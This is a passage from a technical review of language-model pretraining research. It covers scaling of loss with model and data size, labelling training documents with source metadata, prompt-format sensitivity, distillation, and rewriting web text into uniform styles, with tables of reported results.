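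This evidence covers both training time and model size, and it is evidence against the idea that large models learn in a fundamentally different way. It doesn't show what share of capacity goes to meaning and reasoning, because two models can make the same predictions with different numbers of parameters, and the larger model may have more capacity to spare at that point.

Researchers could get better evidence on this question by measuring the loss from wording and the loss from content separately. They could apply Sivan and Tsodyks's paraphrase method to a family of models trained on the same text and see how fast each kind of loss falls with size. Sivan and Tsodyks's averages changed little when they used a smaller Llama model, but two sizes are too few to estimate a trend.

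### Ability near the floor of the loss

If the last reductions in loss come from learning meaning and reasoning, abilities should keep improving even when the loss has almost stopped falling. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports such a case in image-generating models. The researchers trained some of these models further to classify images, and their accuracy continued to improve smoothly as the generative loss approached its irreducible level. For 8-by-8-pixel images, models with nearly a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of that level.

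A loss curve can flatten while a model is still learning at a steady rate. If the irreducible loss is 100 nats per image and the reducible part halves from 8 to 4 to 2 as models grow, the total falls from 108 to 104 to 102. Each step removes half of the remaining reducible loss, and classification can improve steadily over the same steps, even though the total makes progress seem to be ending.

The finding supports Gwern's claim that small reductions in loss near the floor can come with useful gains. It shows that performance on a task changed with model size, but not what the models used their capacity for. Images also contain no choice between synonyms, so the balance between detail and content could be different in text.

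One result on text suggests the opposite. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested OPT and Pythia models on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Accuracy stayed at 19% to 20% as the OPT models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, while the loss on the answers fell by 31%. On simple arithmetic, loss fell by a similar amount, but accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%.

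The loss on the mathematics questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats as the models grew, which means that they gave the right answer a higher probability. Marín instead interprets the result as growing confidence in wrong answers. A model that guessed evenly among the four options would have a loss of 1.39 nats, so the larger models could have reduced their loss just by learning the format, that is, by getting better at replying with one of the options. The test used 250 questions, so the accuracy figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and cautions that the results may not apply to newer ones.

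### Scaling exponents and long-range structure

How quickly capacity shifts, if it does, depends on the exponents in the scaling laws. Researchers usually get these by training models and fitting a curve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives an exponent from the text itself when the amount of training text is the only limit.

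Their derivation uses two measurements. The entropy of the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. If Hₙ is the entropy given the previous n tokens, and H∞ is its limit for very long contexts, then

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The correlation between two tokens also gets weaker with the distance n between them, in proportion to n^(−β).

A model can learn from a correlation only if the training text is long enough to distinguish it from chance. With P tokens of text, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. The greatest distance at which a real correlation stands out, n*, is therefore where n*^(−β) is about P^(−1/2), so

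n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that a model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its remaining reducible loss comes from what lies further back, and is proportional to n*^(−γ). Substituting for n* gives

reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

They measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

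| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Useful context with 10 times the text | Reducible loss with 10 times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.7 times as long | 35% lower |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.4 times as long | 28% lower |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that the models' losses agreed well with the predictions. They also checked the assumption about fast learning and found that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, the extra loss from poor use of the available context fell faster than the overall loss.

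In this theory, a model with more training text improves mainly because it can use tokens from further back. This resembles the later stages of Gwern's ladder, where the clues to the next word are further and further back. Learning long-range structure also takes a lot of text. At the rate for TinyStories, a developer would need about 190,000 times as much text to extend the useful context a thousandfold.

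Long-range structure includes form as well as meaning, however. An argument may depend on a premise from several pages earlier, and the spelling of a word may depend on whether the author used British or American spelling earlier in the text. The theory gives a single exponent for all long-range structure. It also describes the effect of more training text, whereas the division of capacity depends on separate exponents for detail and content as the model gets larger. The experiments tested useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for industrial models trained on trillions of tokens.

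### The 2021 forecast

Nostalgebraist expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language tasks and produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but the reasoning would lead to little. They would be "smart" only in ways that GPT-3, and even GPT-2, already was.

This was wrong as a forecast of what systems built on language models could do. Every answer in the AIME, a school mathematics competition, is a whole number, and only a correct answer counts, however convincing the working is. The larger reasoning model that Fu and colleagues tested solved 17 problems from the 2024 competition with less than a fifth as many parameters as GPT-3.

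That result is much weaker evidence about the fourth step of his argument, which concerns how much ability comes from a lower pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning can raise the chance of a correct proof from 1% to 50% without lowering the model's loss on ordinary text. Developers have also changed the pretraining text, and a model trained on more mathematics can get better at it even if its average loss stays the same.

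Long reasoning at run time further weakens the link between loss and ability, because it can raise a model's score without changing its pretraining loss. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers does far more computation than one that has to answer at once. It can also find and correct its mistakes, so a single wrong step doesn't have to ruin the result.

Nostalgebraist had described something like this in his exchange with janus. He thought of his own reasoning as a game between a "babbler", which produces arguments that sound like him, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. GPT-3 seemed to him to have only the babbler, because it had to keep every token it wrote and continue from there. He doubted that a transformer would develop the whole procedure internally, and thought a language model might work better as part of a larger system. A model that can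 write out an attempt, reject it and start again before answering has some of what he thought GPT-3 lacked.

Pretraining still contributes, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a base model sometimes produces. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, so some of the abilities it reveals may already have been present in base models that did badly when researchers only prompted them. To find out how much of the performance comes from pretraining, researchers could take base models of different sizes trained on the same text, give them all the same reinforcement learning and the same time to reason, and compare their scores with their pretraining losses. If scores rose steeply as loss fell, that would support the fourth step. If small models did nearly as well as large ones, most of the performance would come from the later training and the extra reasoning.

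## Telling the model the source and style during training

Developers usually discard a document's source before pretraining a model on it. The model must then infer from the opening words whether the text is a news report, a forum post or a manual, and it spreads its probability over these possibilities until the text makes the style clear. A label at the start, such as the name of the website, provides this information immediately. Labels should help if inferring the style takes up capacity or training that could go to content.

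### How much a label can save

Suppose a collection of text comes equally from two sources. Writers in one choose "while" three-quarters of the time and "whilst" otherwise, and writers in the other do the reverse. A perfect predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of 0.81 bits at each such choice. Without a label, its expected loss is 1 bit at the first choice, 0.95 at the second and 0.93 at the third, because earlier choices give evidence about the source. The label saves 0.19 bits, then 0.14, then 0.11. However long the text, the expected savings never total more than 1 bit, the information needed to identify one of two equally likely sources.

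The same limit holds for any number of sources. Let s be the source and x the text. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | s) − log p(x) = log p(s | x) − log p(s) ≤ −log p(s)

The left-hand side is how much the label lowers a perfect predictor's total loss on the text. The inequality holds because p(s | x) cannot exceed 1. With 1,024 equally likely sources, −log p(s) is 10 bits, so over 1,000 tokens the label lowers the loss by at most 0.01 bits per token. That is less than 0.3% of the loss of a model that averages 3.7 bits per token.

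A real model can save more, because it is worse than a perfect predictor at recognising the source and adapting to it. On average,

saving = information the label carries about the text + KL divergence without the label − KL divergence with it

If a label that carries 10 bits lowered a model's loss by 50 bits over a document, the other 40 bits would have to come from a fall in KL divergence, the part of the loss caused by the model's own prediction errors.

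Labelling training text with its source and style may reduce the computation needed to identify the source, and may avoid updates that would otherwise push the model towards the wrong style. It doesn't reduce the number of styles the model has to store. To predict a forum post, the model still has to represent how people write forum posts, and it also has to learn what each label implies.

### Website names as labels

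*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 language model by Keskar and colleagues. Its training documents began with "control codes", such as the domain they came from, so a user could choose a style by starting the prompt with a code. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead put quality scores in front of the training documents, so a user could ask for text with a high score. The scores came from a reward model, which estimates how much people would like a text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with these scores made toxic output less common even when the prompt contained no score.

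Gao and colleagues asked whether labels also help a model learn faster. Their method, MeCo, puts the name of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90% of training. The model isn't trained to predict the name, because including it in the loss slightly lowered task scores in early tests. The last 10% of training uses documents without labels, so that the model also works without them.

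The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a collection of filtered web text. The scores are averages over ten tasks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Each prompt included five worked examples and no labels.

| Training | Tokens | Perplexity on held-out text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 55.7% |
| With labels | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.7% |
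| Standard | 240 billion | 12.9 | 56.7% |

The labelled model matched the score of a standard model trained on 50% more text, so it needed 33% less text for the same score. Converted to bits, its loss was about 0.01 per token higher than that of the standard model trained on the same amount of text. Training the standard model on the extra 80 billion tokens lowered its loss by about 0.03 bits per token, so ranking the three models by loss would put the labelled model last.

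The one-point average gain is uneven across the ten tasks. Scores rose by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA and by 3.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Those two tasks account for 8.5 of the net 10 points gained across all ten, and scores on three others fell. Some of the gain could be luck, because the standard model's OpenBookQA score varied a lot during training, dropping from 50.2% after 48 billion tokens to 46.0% at the end.

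Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate how much scores vary between runs, they repeated the last tenth of the standard run with three different sets of text, and the average score stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%. Those three runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so fully separate runs would probably differ more. The other comparisons are better evidence, and they all favour labels.

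| Parameters | Training text | Standard | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | DCLM (80 billion tokens) | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 50.5% | 51.6% |

OpenBookQA scores improved in all six, by 0.8 to 5.2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The smallest model gained the least, although one might expect it to gain the most if labels worked mainly by freeing scarce capacity. Single runs are too noisy to establish a trend, however.

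The unlabelled phase was essential. A model trained only on labelled text scored just 50.3% when tested without labels. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents throughout training gave 56.4%, slightly less than saving them for the end.

Gao and colleagues then changed the labels to see which property mattered. Replacing each website's name with a meaningless hash, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", gave the same 56.7%. The hash still shows which documents come from the same site, and it carries as many bits as the name. Short topic descriptions written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, although writing them took about as much computation as training the model. Shortening the label to an ending such as "org" gave 56.2%. The researchers conclude that labels help by grouping documents. They suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups or may form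 a better-organised representation of the text, but they did not establish which.

The names do matter if a user wants to choose a style after training. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the labelled model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The parameters were identical in both tests, so the score depends partly on which kind of writer the model is imitating.

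### Labels and stored facts

The idea of using website names as labels came from an experiment on learning facts. Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented biographies to get the estimate of 2 bits per parameter, mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk. The junk biographies described 100 million people, far too many for the model to learn. The model saw each useful person 100 times, but each junk person so rarely that it learned almost nothing about them.

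With the junk added, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without it. Longer training helped, but even after 1,000 exposures they stored less than models trained on 100 exposures without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token in front of every useful biography. After 100 exposures, models stored ten times as much as they had without the token, or half as much as they would have without junk. After 300, they matched models trained on 100 exposures without junk.

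One biography in eight is useful, so the label supplies log₂ 8, or 3 bits, while a person's details amount to about 47 bits. A perfect predictor could use the label to lower its loss by at most 3 bits per useful biography, but this bound doesn't limit how much the label can change what a model learns during training. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that models detect, without being told, which labels mark text worth memorising and concentrate on that text.

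This is weak evidence that wording crowds out facts. The useful and junk biographies were written in the same style, so the label did not help with wording. The harm came from a large number of facts that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead filled the seven parts with repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did with no junk. Punctuation, headings and stock phrases are much more like these repeated biographies than like the biographies of 100 million people. The harmful junk is closer to a web page full of product serial numbers, which is Allen-Zhu and Li's own example.

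### Short prompts

A model that always receives a label gets less practice at working out the source. Higuchi and colleagues tested whether this matters with an artificial language, so that they knew exactly what a label revealed. They generated each text in five stages, choosing one of two sets of grammar rules at each stage, which gave 32 possible grammars. Labels revealed none of the five choices, the first one, the first three, or all five. Half of the training texts had labels.

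The models then had to continue a text without a label. A continuation counted as correct only if the whole text obeyed one of the grammars.

| Prompt length in tokens | No labels in training | One choice labelled | Three labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

With a five-token prompt, training on detailed labels ruined the model's performance. With longer prompts, models trained on partial labels did somewhat better than the model trained without labels. The model trained on full labels never clearly beat the one trained without them, since differences of one or two points are within the variation between measurements.

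Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the prediction into two steps. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the label, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(j | x) p(y | x, j)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. Training with labels gives the model practice at the second factor, continuing a text whose grammar it knows. It gives less practice at the first, inferring the grammar from the prompt. A long prompt makes the inference easy, so the extra skill at the second step shows. A short prompt leaves the model stuck at the first.

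They checked this by training simple classifiers to predict the label from the models' internal features. After five tokens, the classifiers did hardly better than guessing on the models trained with three or five labelled choices, but noticeably better on the unlabelled model. Most of the gap had closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

These differences did not show up in the log loss on text without labels. The models' losses agreed to within about 0.0005 at every measured position, including those just after a five-token prompt, where the rate of correct continuations ranged from 81% to zero. As in the earlier 100-step example, one mistake is enough to ruin the whole result. When labels were supplied at test time, the models trained on them had a much lower loss.

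With real text, the benefit of labels also depends on prompt length, but less strongly. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labelled 90% of the documents with full web addresses and mixed in the unlabelled rest throughout training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the labels raised the average over nine tasks from 46.7% to 47.8%, and the labelled model matched the standard one after only 60 billion tokens. With no examples, the average rose only from 46.7% to 46.9%. Five examples make the prompt longer, which gives the model more evidence about the kind of text it should continue. Gao and colleagues' main results also come from prompts with five examples, so they don't rule out a smaller benefit on short questions.

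Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version, with the unlabelled documents saved for the end, scored 46.7%, the same as standard training. They suggest that differences in training text, model or testing software may explain this. Both groups found that web addresses help, but they disagree about whether to mix in the unlabelled text or keep it until last.

### Which labels help

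In the same experiments, labels for educational quality or for topic and format did not raise the average score, although the topic labels helped steer what the model wrote. Adding a quality score to the web address removed the benefit of the address, and the average fell to 46.1%.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier labels were too coarse. They repeated the experiment with finer quality scores and with free-form descriptions of topic and format written by a language model. They also tried putting the label after the text, so that the model had to predict it.

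| Label | Possible values | Label before the text | Label after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web address | unlimited | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, one digit | 3 | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, two digits | about 26 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 576 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | unlimited | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 1 | 47.1% | not tested |

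Standard training scored 46.7%. The differences are small. The researchers averaged three runs for each label that beat standard training, but the standard scores probably come from one run, since they match those in the earlier paper task by task.

If the gains are real, the number of bits in a label doesn't explain them. A quality score with 26 values (at most 4.7 bits) helped, while a label with 576 categories (up to 9.2 bits) did not. The five meaningless tokens carried no information, since they were the same for every document, but still produced nearly half the gain of a web address. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, as if the model had learned to use them for its own quality label.

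The benefit of labels placed after the text is even harder to explain by reduced guessing. A model reads from left to right, so a label at the end cannot help it predict the document. The model has to infer the topic or quality from the text and is then trained to predict the label, so it gets more practice at inference. Free-form descriptions of topic and format gave the same average whether they came before or after the text. Labels may therefore help partly by making the model represent what kind of text it has read, whether or not they also reduce guessing.

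Tests of the models' internal features fit this explanation. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on the features after at most 100 tokens to identify a document's topic, its quality, and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. Features from the standard model gave the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. Models trained with web addresses were among the best at telling the writers apart, so the labels did not make them discard information about style. Higuchi and colleagues found the reverse with short prompts, but their labelled models had nearly caught up by 100 tokens.

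Training loss was again a poor guide to task scores. Of the labels that raised task scores, only web addresses placed before the text made the loss fall visibly faster. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying. A web address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy when they appear in the text. Such an address carries content as well as style, so the 10-bit limit for naming one of 1,024 sources doesn't apply to it. Better task performance doesn't require copying, however, since two-digit quality scores also raised the average task score without revealing any words in the text.

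### Labels in 2026

Later work has made labels more detailed. *KoCo* (2026) uses a language model to tag each document with its type of source, its type of content and how long its information is likely to stay true, from "ephemeral" to "evergreen". It trains models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on 8 billion tokens. *Steerable by Design* (2026) divides documents into segments of 128 tokens, extracts features of each segment with one of Google's Gemma models, and trains models with 400 million and 3 billion parameters. Labelling every segment raises the limit on what labels can save. A ten-bit label for every 128 tokens can save at most about 0.08 bits per token, about eight times as much as one for every 1,000 tokens. But such detailed labels also contain information that a user's prompt is less likely to reveal. The models in both papers are smaller than Gao and colleagues' largest,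 which has 8 billion parameters.

Developers have also used labels in large-scale pretraining. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. The model's developers expected these labels to reduce uncertainty about the text that follows. At first they trained the model to predict the labels too, which Gao and colleagues had found slightly harmful. Later in pretraining they stopped counting the loss on labels, reasoning that the model had already learned to use them and that all further training should go to the text. Their choice shows that they considered labels worth using, but measuring the benefit would require an otherwise identical model trained without them.

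## Fixing one format and one voice

Even when source labels indicate which style to expect, a model still has to learn every style in its training text. A developer could instead choose one format and one voice. Specifying them in a prompt removes uncertainty while the model is answering, but it doesn't change the parameters, so it frees no storage. Training on text in one format could free some storage because it changes what the model uses its parameters for.

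### Prompts

In janus's sorting test, GPT-3 scored 28% with a plain request, 50% with examples and 76% with a Python-style prompt. One way to account for the differences is to split success into two steps:

chance of a right answer = chance of treating the prompt as a sorting task × chance of then sorting correctly

Suppose GPT-3 sorted correctly 80% of the time once it treated the prompt as a sorting task. The three scores would then mean that it treated the prompt that way 35%, 63% and 95% of the time, and that the plain request's ambiguity hid more than half of its sorting ability. Other explanations fit the scores equally well. If GPT-3 was relying on memorized text from programming tutorials, as nostalgebraist suspected, the Python prompt may have helped it retrieve more useful text.

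Later models are also sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, who found performance gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) reports tests of models released in 2025 on 50 electrical grid calculations, using four prompt formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.257 with a narrative prompt and 0.789 with a structured one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average error varied less, from 0.545 to 0.772, and its worst format was Gemini's best. The best format therefore depended on the model, though the benchmark had only 50 cases.

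A low score can also come from how researchers extract the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 answers from four models and attributes much of the difference in accuracy between formats to answers that the marking program could not read. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), one wording of a maths prompt led Qwen3-8B to copy part of the prompt's template in 43.8% of its answers. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count these answers as failures at maths.

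Changing the words of a question affects a model's accuracy more than rearranging them. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and gave them to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. For GPT-5-mini, the drops were 9.3 and 1.8 points, respectively.

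Some of the loss from synonyms probably comes from changes in meaning. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the rewriting turned the answer "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of his theory, so knowing the theory was less useful to a model after the change.

Making a model larger does not reliably remove the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a study in which scores varied slightly more across prompts for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat than for the 7-billion-parameter version, although the larger model's average score was higher. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites another study in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, but still sensitive.

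### Post-training

Post-training can make one format and voice the default, so that users don't have to specify them. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study (Ouyang et al.), people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have stored as many facts, because at 2 bits per parameter it had room for 2.6 billion bits, compared with 350 billion for GPT-3. But it was better at giving people what they had asked for, which was a large part of what they were judging.

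Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined which tokens such tuning changes. They took answers from tuned models and checked which tokens the base model would have produced after the same preceding text. Most tokens were the same, and those that differed were mainly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. A base model given an instruction and as few as three example answers could match some tuned models. For these models, much of the benefit of tuning came from selecting a voice the base model could already produce.

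However, counting tokens can understate the change. In Fu and colleagues' comparison of two reasoning models, the differences that altered the reasoning made up only 4.9% of tokens but greatly affected the final answers. The test also gave the base model the tuned model's partial answer, which had already set the voice and approach.

Post-training can also add ability. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned models on increasing numbers of examples. The models learned the style from a handful of examples, but their scores on tasks such as mathematics kept rising, roughly following a power law in the number of examples. Later reasoning models have gained further ability from reinforcement learning.

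A model can also learn the format of an answer without learning to answer correctly. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two 600-million-parameter models trained on human-written text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Neither could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers tuned it on conversations and about 40,000 practice questions. Both then scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

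None of these results shows that using a single voice saves capacity. The base model learns the web's many styles before tuning, and a short tuning run may not erase them.

### Learning from one teacher's wording

To save that capacity, a developer has to narrow the styles before the model learns them. In an early test from machine translation, *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large "teacher" model translate the training sentences, then trained a smaller "student" on those translations instead of the human ones. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

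A sentence usually has several good translations, and human translators choose among them for reasons that aren't in the source sentence. The teacher chooses more consistently, so the student has fewer habits to learn. The teacher is also a neural network, so its choices are ones that such a network can compute from the source.

The benefit is easiest to see in models that predict all the words of a translation at once. Suppose half the translators write "many thanks" and half write "thank you". A model that predicts each word separately will give equal probability to "many" and "thank" as the first word, and to "thanks" and "you" as the second. Half of its outputs will then be "many you" or "thank thanks". If the teacher always writes "thank you", the model learns only that phrase and doesn't mix the two.

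*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou et al., 2019) found that the best training text for such models depended on the student's capacity. Weaker students did best with simpler, more uniform translations, while stronger ones could benefit from more variety. An ordinary language model is less likely to mix phrases because "many" is already in its input when it predicts "thanks", so uniform wording may help it less.

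Another approach is to leave the teacher's variety in place and change how the student is scored. Because log loss rewards breadth, a student that cannot match the teacher spreads its probability widely. MiniLLM, introduced by Gu, Dong and colleagues in 2023, reverses the usual KL divergence, which is also called forward KL. If p is the teacher's probability for an output and q is the student's, the new version is

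reverse KL = Σ q log q/p

The reverse version weights each output by how often the student writes it. The student is therefore penalized only slightly for leaving out one of the teacher's good answers, but heavily for writing something the teacher would almost never write. In this invented example, the teacher gives two good answers a probability of 49.5% each and nonsense 1%, and neither student has the capacity to match the teacher.

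| Student | First answer | Second answer | Nonsense | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers both answers | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| Concentrates on one | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.30 | 0.91 |

The student that writes nonsense 30% of the time scores better on forward KL than the one that almost always answers well, but worse on reverse KL. Gu and colleagues reported that students trained with reverse KL gave better responses, in model families from 120 million to 13 billion parameters. However, a student trained this way almost never gives the second answer, so if a later task needs that answer, repeated attempts or reinforcement learning will rarely find it.

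### Simple stories

A developer can also build the whole training text around a narrow style. *TinyStories* (2023) limited its stories to words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Models far smaller than the leading ones of the time learned from them to write fluent, consistent stories of several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. The paper concluded that web text had been too broad for such small models to learn the more complex aspects of language.

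The stories are also much easier to predict than ordinary text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports a loss of about 1.11 nats per token for a 160-million-parameter model trained on them. OLMo-2-7B, which has more than 40 times as many parameters, had a loss of about 2.5 nats per token on the Wikipedia passages in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The two models split text into different tokens, so these losses are not directly comparable.

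But *TinyStories* simplifies content as well as wording. A model never trained on chemistry or contract law has fewer facts to store, so we can't tell from its fluency how much capacity the simple wording saved. The stories are also repetitive. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) introduces a successor collection with more varied phrasing.

### Rewriting the web

Rewriting existing pages keeps more of their content. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used the open model Mistral-7B to rewrite web pages from C4 as questions and answers. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens each, repeating text where necessary. The scores are average accuracies on eight tests of general understanding and five of specialised knowledge.

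| Training text | General understanding | Specialised knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| All of C4 | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Half of C4, rewritten | 49.4% | 45.0% |
| Half of C4, original and rewritten | 49.4% | 45.5% |

Rewriting half of C4 therefore helped more than adding the other half. The comparison gives every model the same amount of training but leaves out the compute used for rewriting. Maini and colleagues estimate that rewriting takes 25,000 GPU-hours and training one model takes 6,000, although the training speed they report implies closer to 11,000 for training. A developer needs to rewrite the text only once and can use it to train many models.

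The choice of format affected test scores. In a smaller experiment that mixed rewritten pages with the originals, pages rewritten as questions and answers gave average scores of 48.4% and 45.0%, while a Wikipedia-like style gave 46.7% and 40.8%. The question-and-answer format was also closer to the tests, which consist of questions. No single style gave the lowest perplexity on all 21 other kinds of text. Maini and colleagues calculated that choosing the best style for each kind would improve perplexity by 16%.

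In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared more formats. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Half of the training text was original web pages and half was pages rewritten by the small model Gemma 3 1B, except in the first row below. The scores are averages over 12 tests.

| Training text | Average score |
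|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia-like paraphrase | 13.1 |
| Tutorial | 14.3 |
| Questions and answers (FAQ) | 14.5 |
| Table, with a question about it | 14.8 |
| Maths problem, with a solution | 15.3 |

The Wikipedia-like paraphrase, which comes closest to changing only the voice, raised the score by 1.3 points. The maths format raised it by 3.5, but it also adds a problem and its solution to the page. Original pages from DCLM, a different web collection, scored 13.8, so choosing better pages raised the score more than paraphrasing these did.

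A uniform style may also help less as models grow. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) compared Wikipedia-like rewriting with their own method, which trains a small model to improve a text while keeping its meaning, length and structure, including any headings and lists. In each case, they rewrote half of the distinct training text. On their scale, random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

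| Parameters | Web text only | Wikipedia-like rewriting | Rewriting that keeps the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

Wikipedia-like rewriting helped the smallest model slightly and hurt the largest. This would be expected if uniform wording saves capacity that only small models lack. But the rewriting also left out more of the original information, which may hurt larger models more. At all three model sizes, keeping the variety of structure gave better results than imposing one style.

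### Controls for knowledge and selection

A rewriting model can improve training text in ways unrelated to saving capacity, such as correcting errors, adding information from its own training and removing advertisements. Researchers may also keep only the best rewritten pages. In the experiment with C4, the model trained only on rewritten pages scored 9.9 points higher on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, than the model trained on half of the original collection. That difference was about 60% of its total gain across the eight general tests. Maini and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have corrected misconceptions while rewriting the pages.

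Niklaus and colleagues found little sign that larger rewriting models produce better text, as they should if the rewriting model's knowledge were the main benefit. With the maths format, the score was 13.8 when a 270-million-parameter model did the rewriting, 15.3 with 1 billion parameters and 14.8 with 27 billion. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar test in which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote new training text about a collection of documents for another model of the same size and similar ability. The second model kept improving as the amount of text grew. These results make it less likely that superior knowledge explains most of the gains, but even a small rewriting model may know things that a newly trained model does not.

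Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, restricted outside knowledge more directly by rewarding their rewriting models for staying faithful to the source. They used these models to turn a small collection of web pages into paraphrases, questions and other versions. Training on these versions was equivalent to adding 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as ordinary repetition was. The gain came from presenting the same information in more forms, which is the opposite of fixing one format.

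*Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) comes closest to testing style alone. Velasco and Roque had Llama 3.1 8B simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages one paragraph at a time, using shorter sentences and more common words. If a paragraph was unsuitable or its simplification failed a length check, they removed it from both the original and simplified collections. The simplified text had about half as many different words and 15% fewer tokens.

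They then trained models of six sizes on each version. The table gives the average score on seven language tasks after further training on each task, and accuracy on ARC Easy, the set of school science questions, without further training.

| Parameters | Seven tasks, original text | Seven tasks, simplified | ARC Easy, original text | ARC Easy, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 67.4 | 67.1 | 33.3% | 31.9% |
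| 58 million | 67.9 | 68.3 | 39.1% | 33.6% |
| 79 million | 68.9 | 68.8 | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 124 million | 68.9 | 69.7 | 38.1% | 38.9% |
| 256 million | 69.8 | 70.3 | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| 500 million | 71.2 | 70.8 | 41.0% | 34.0% |

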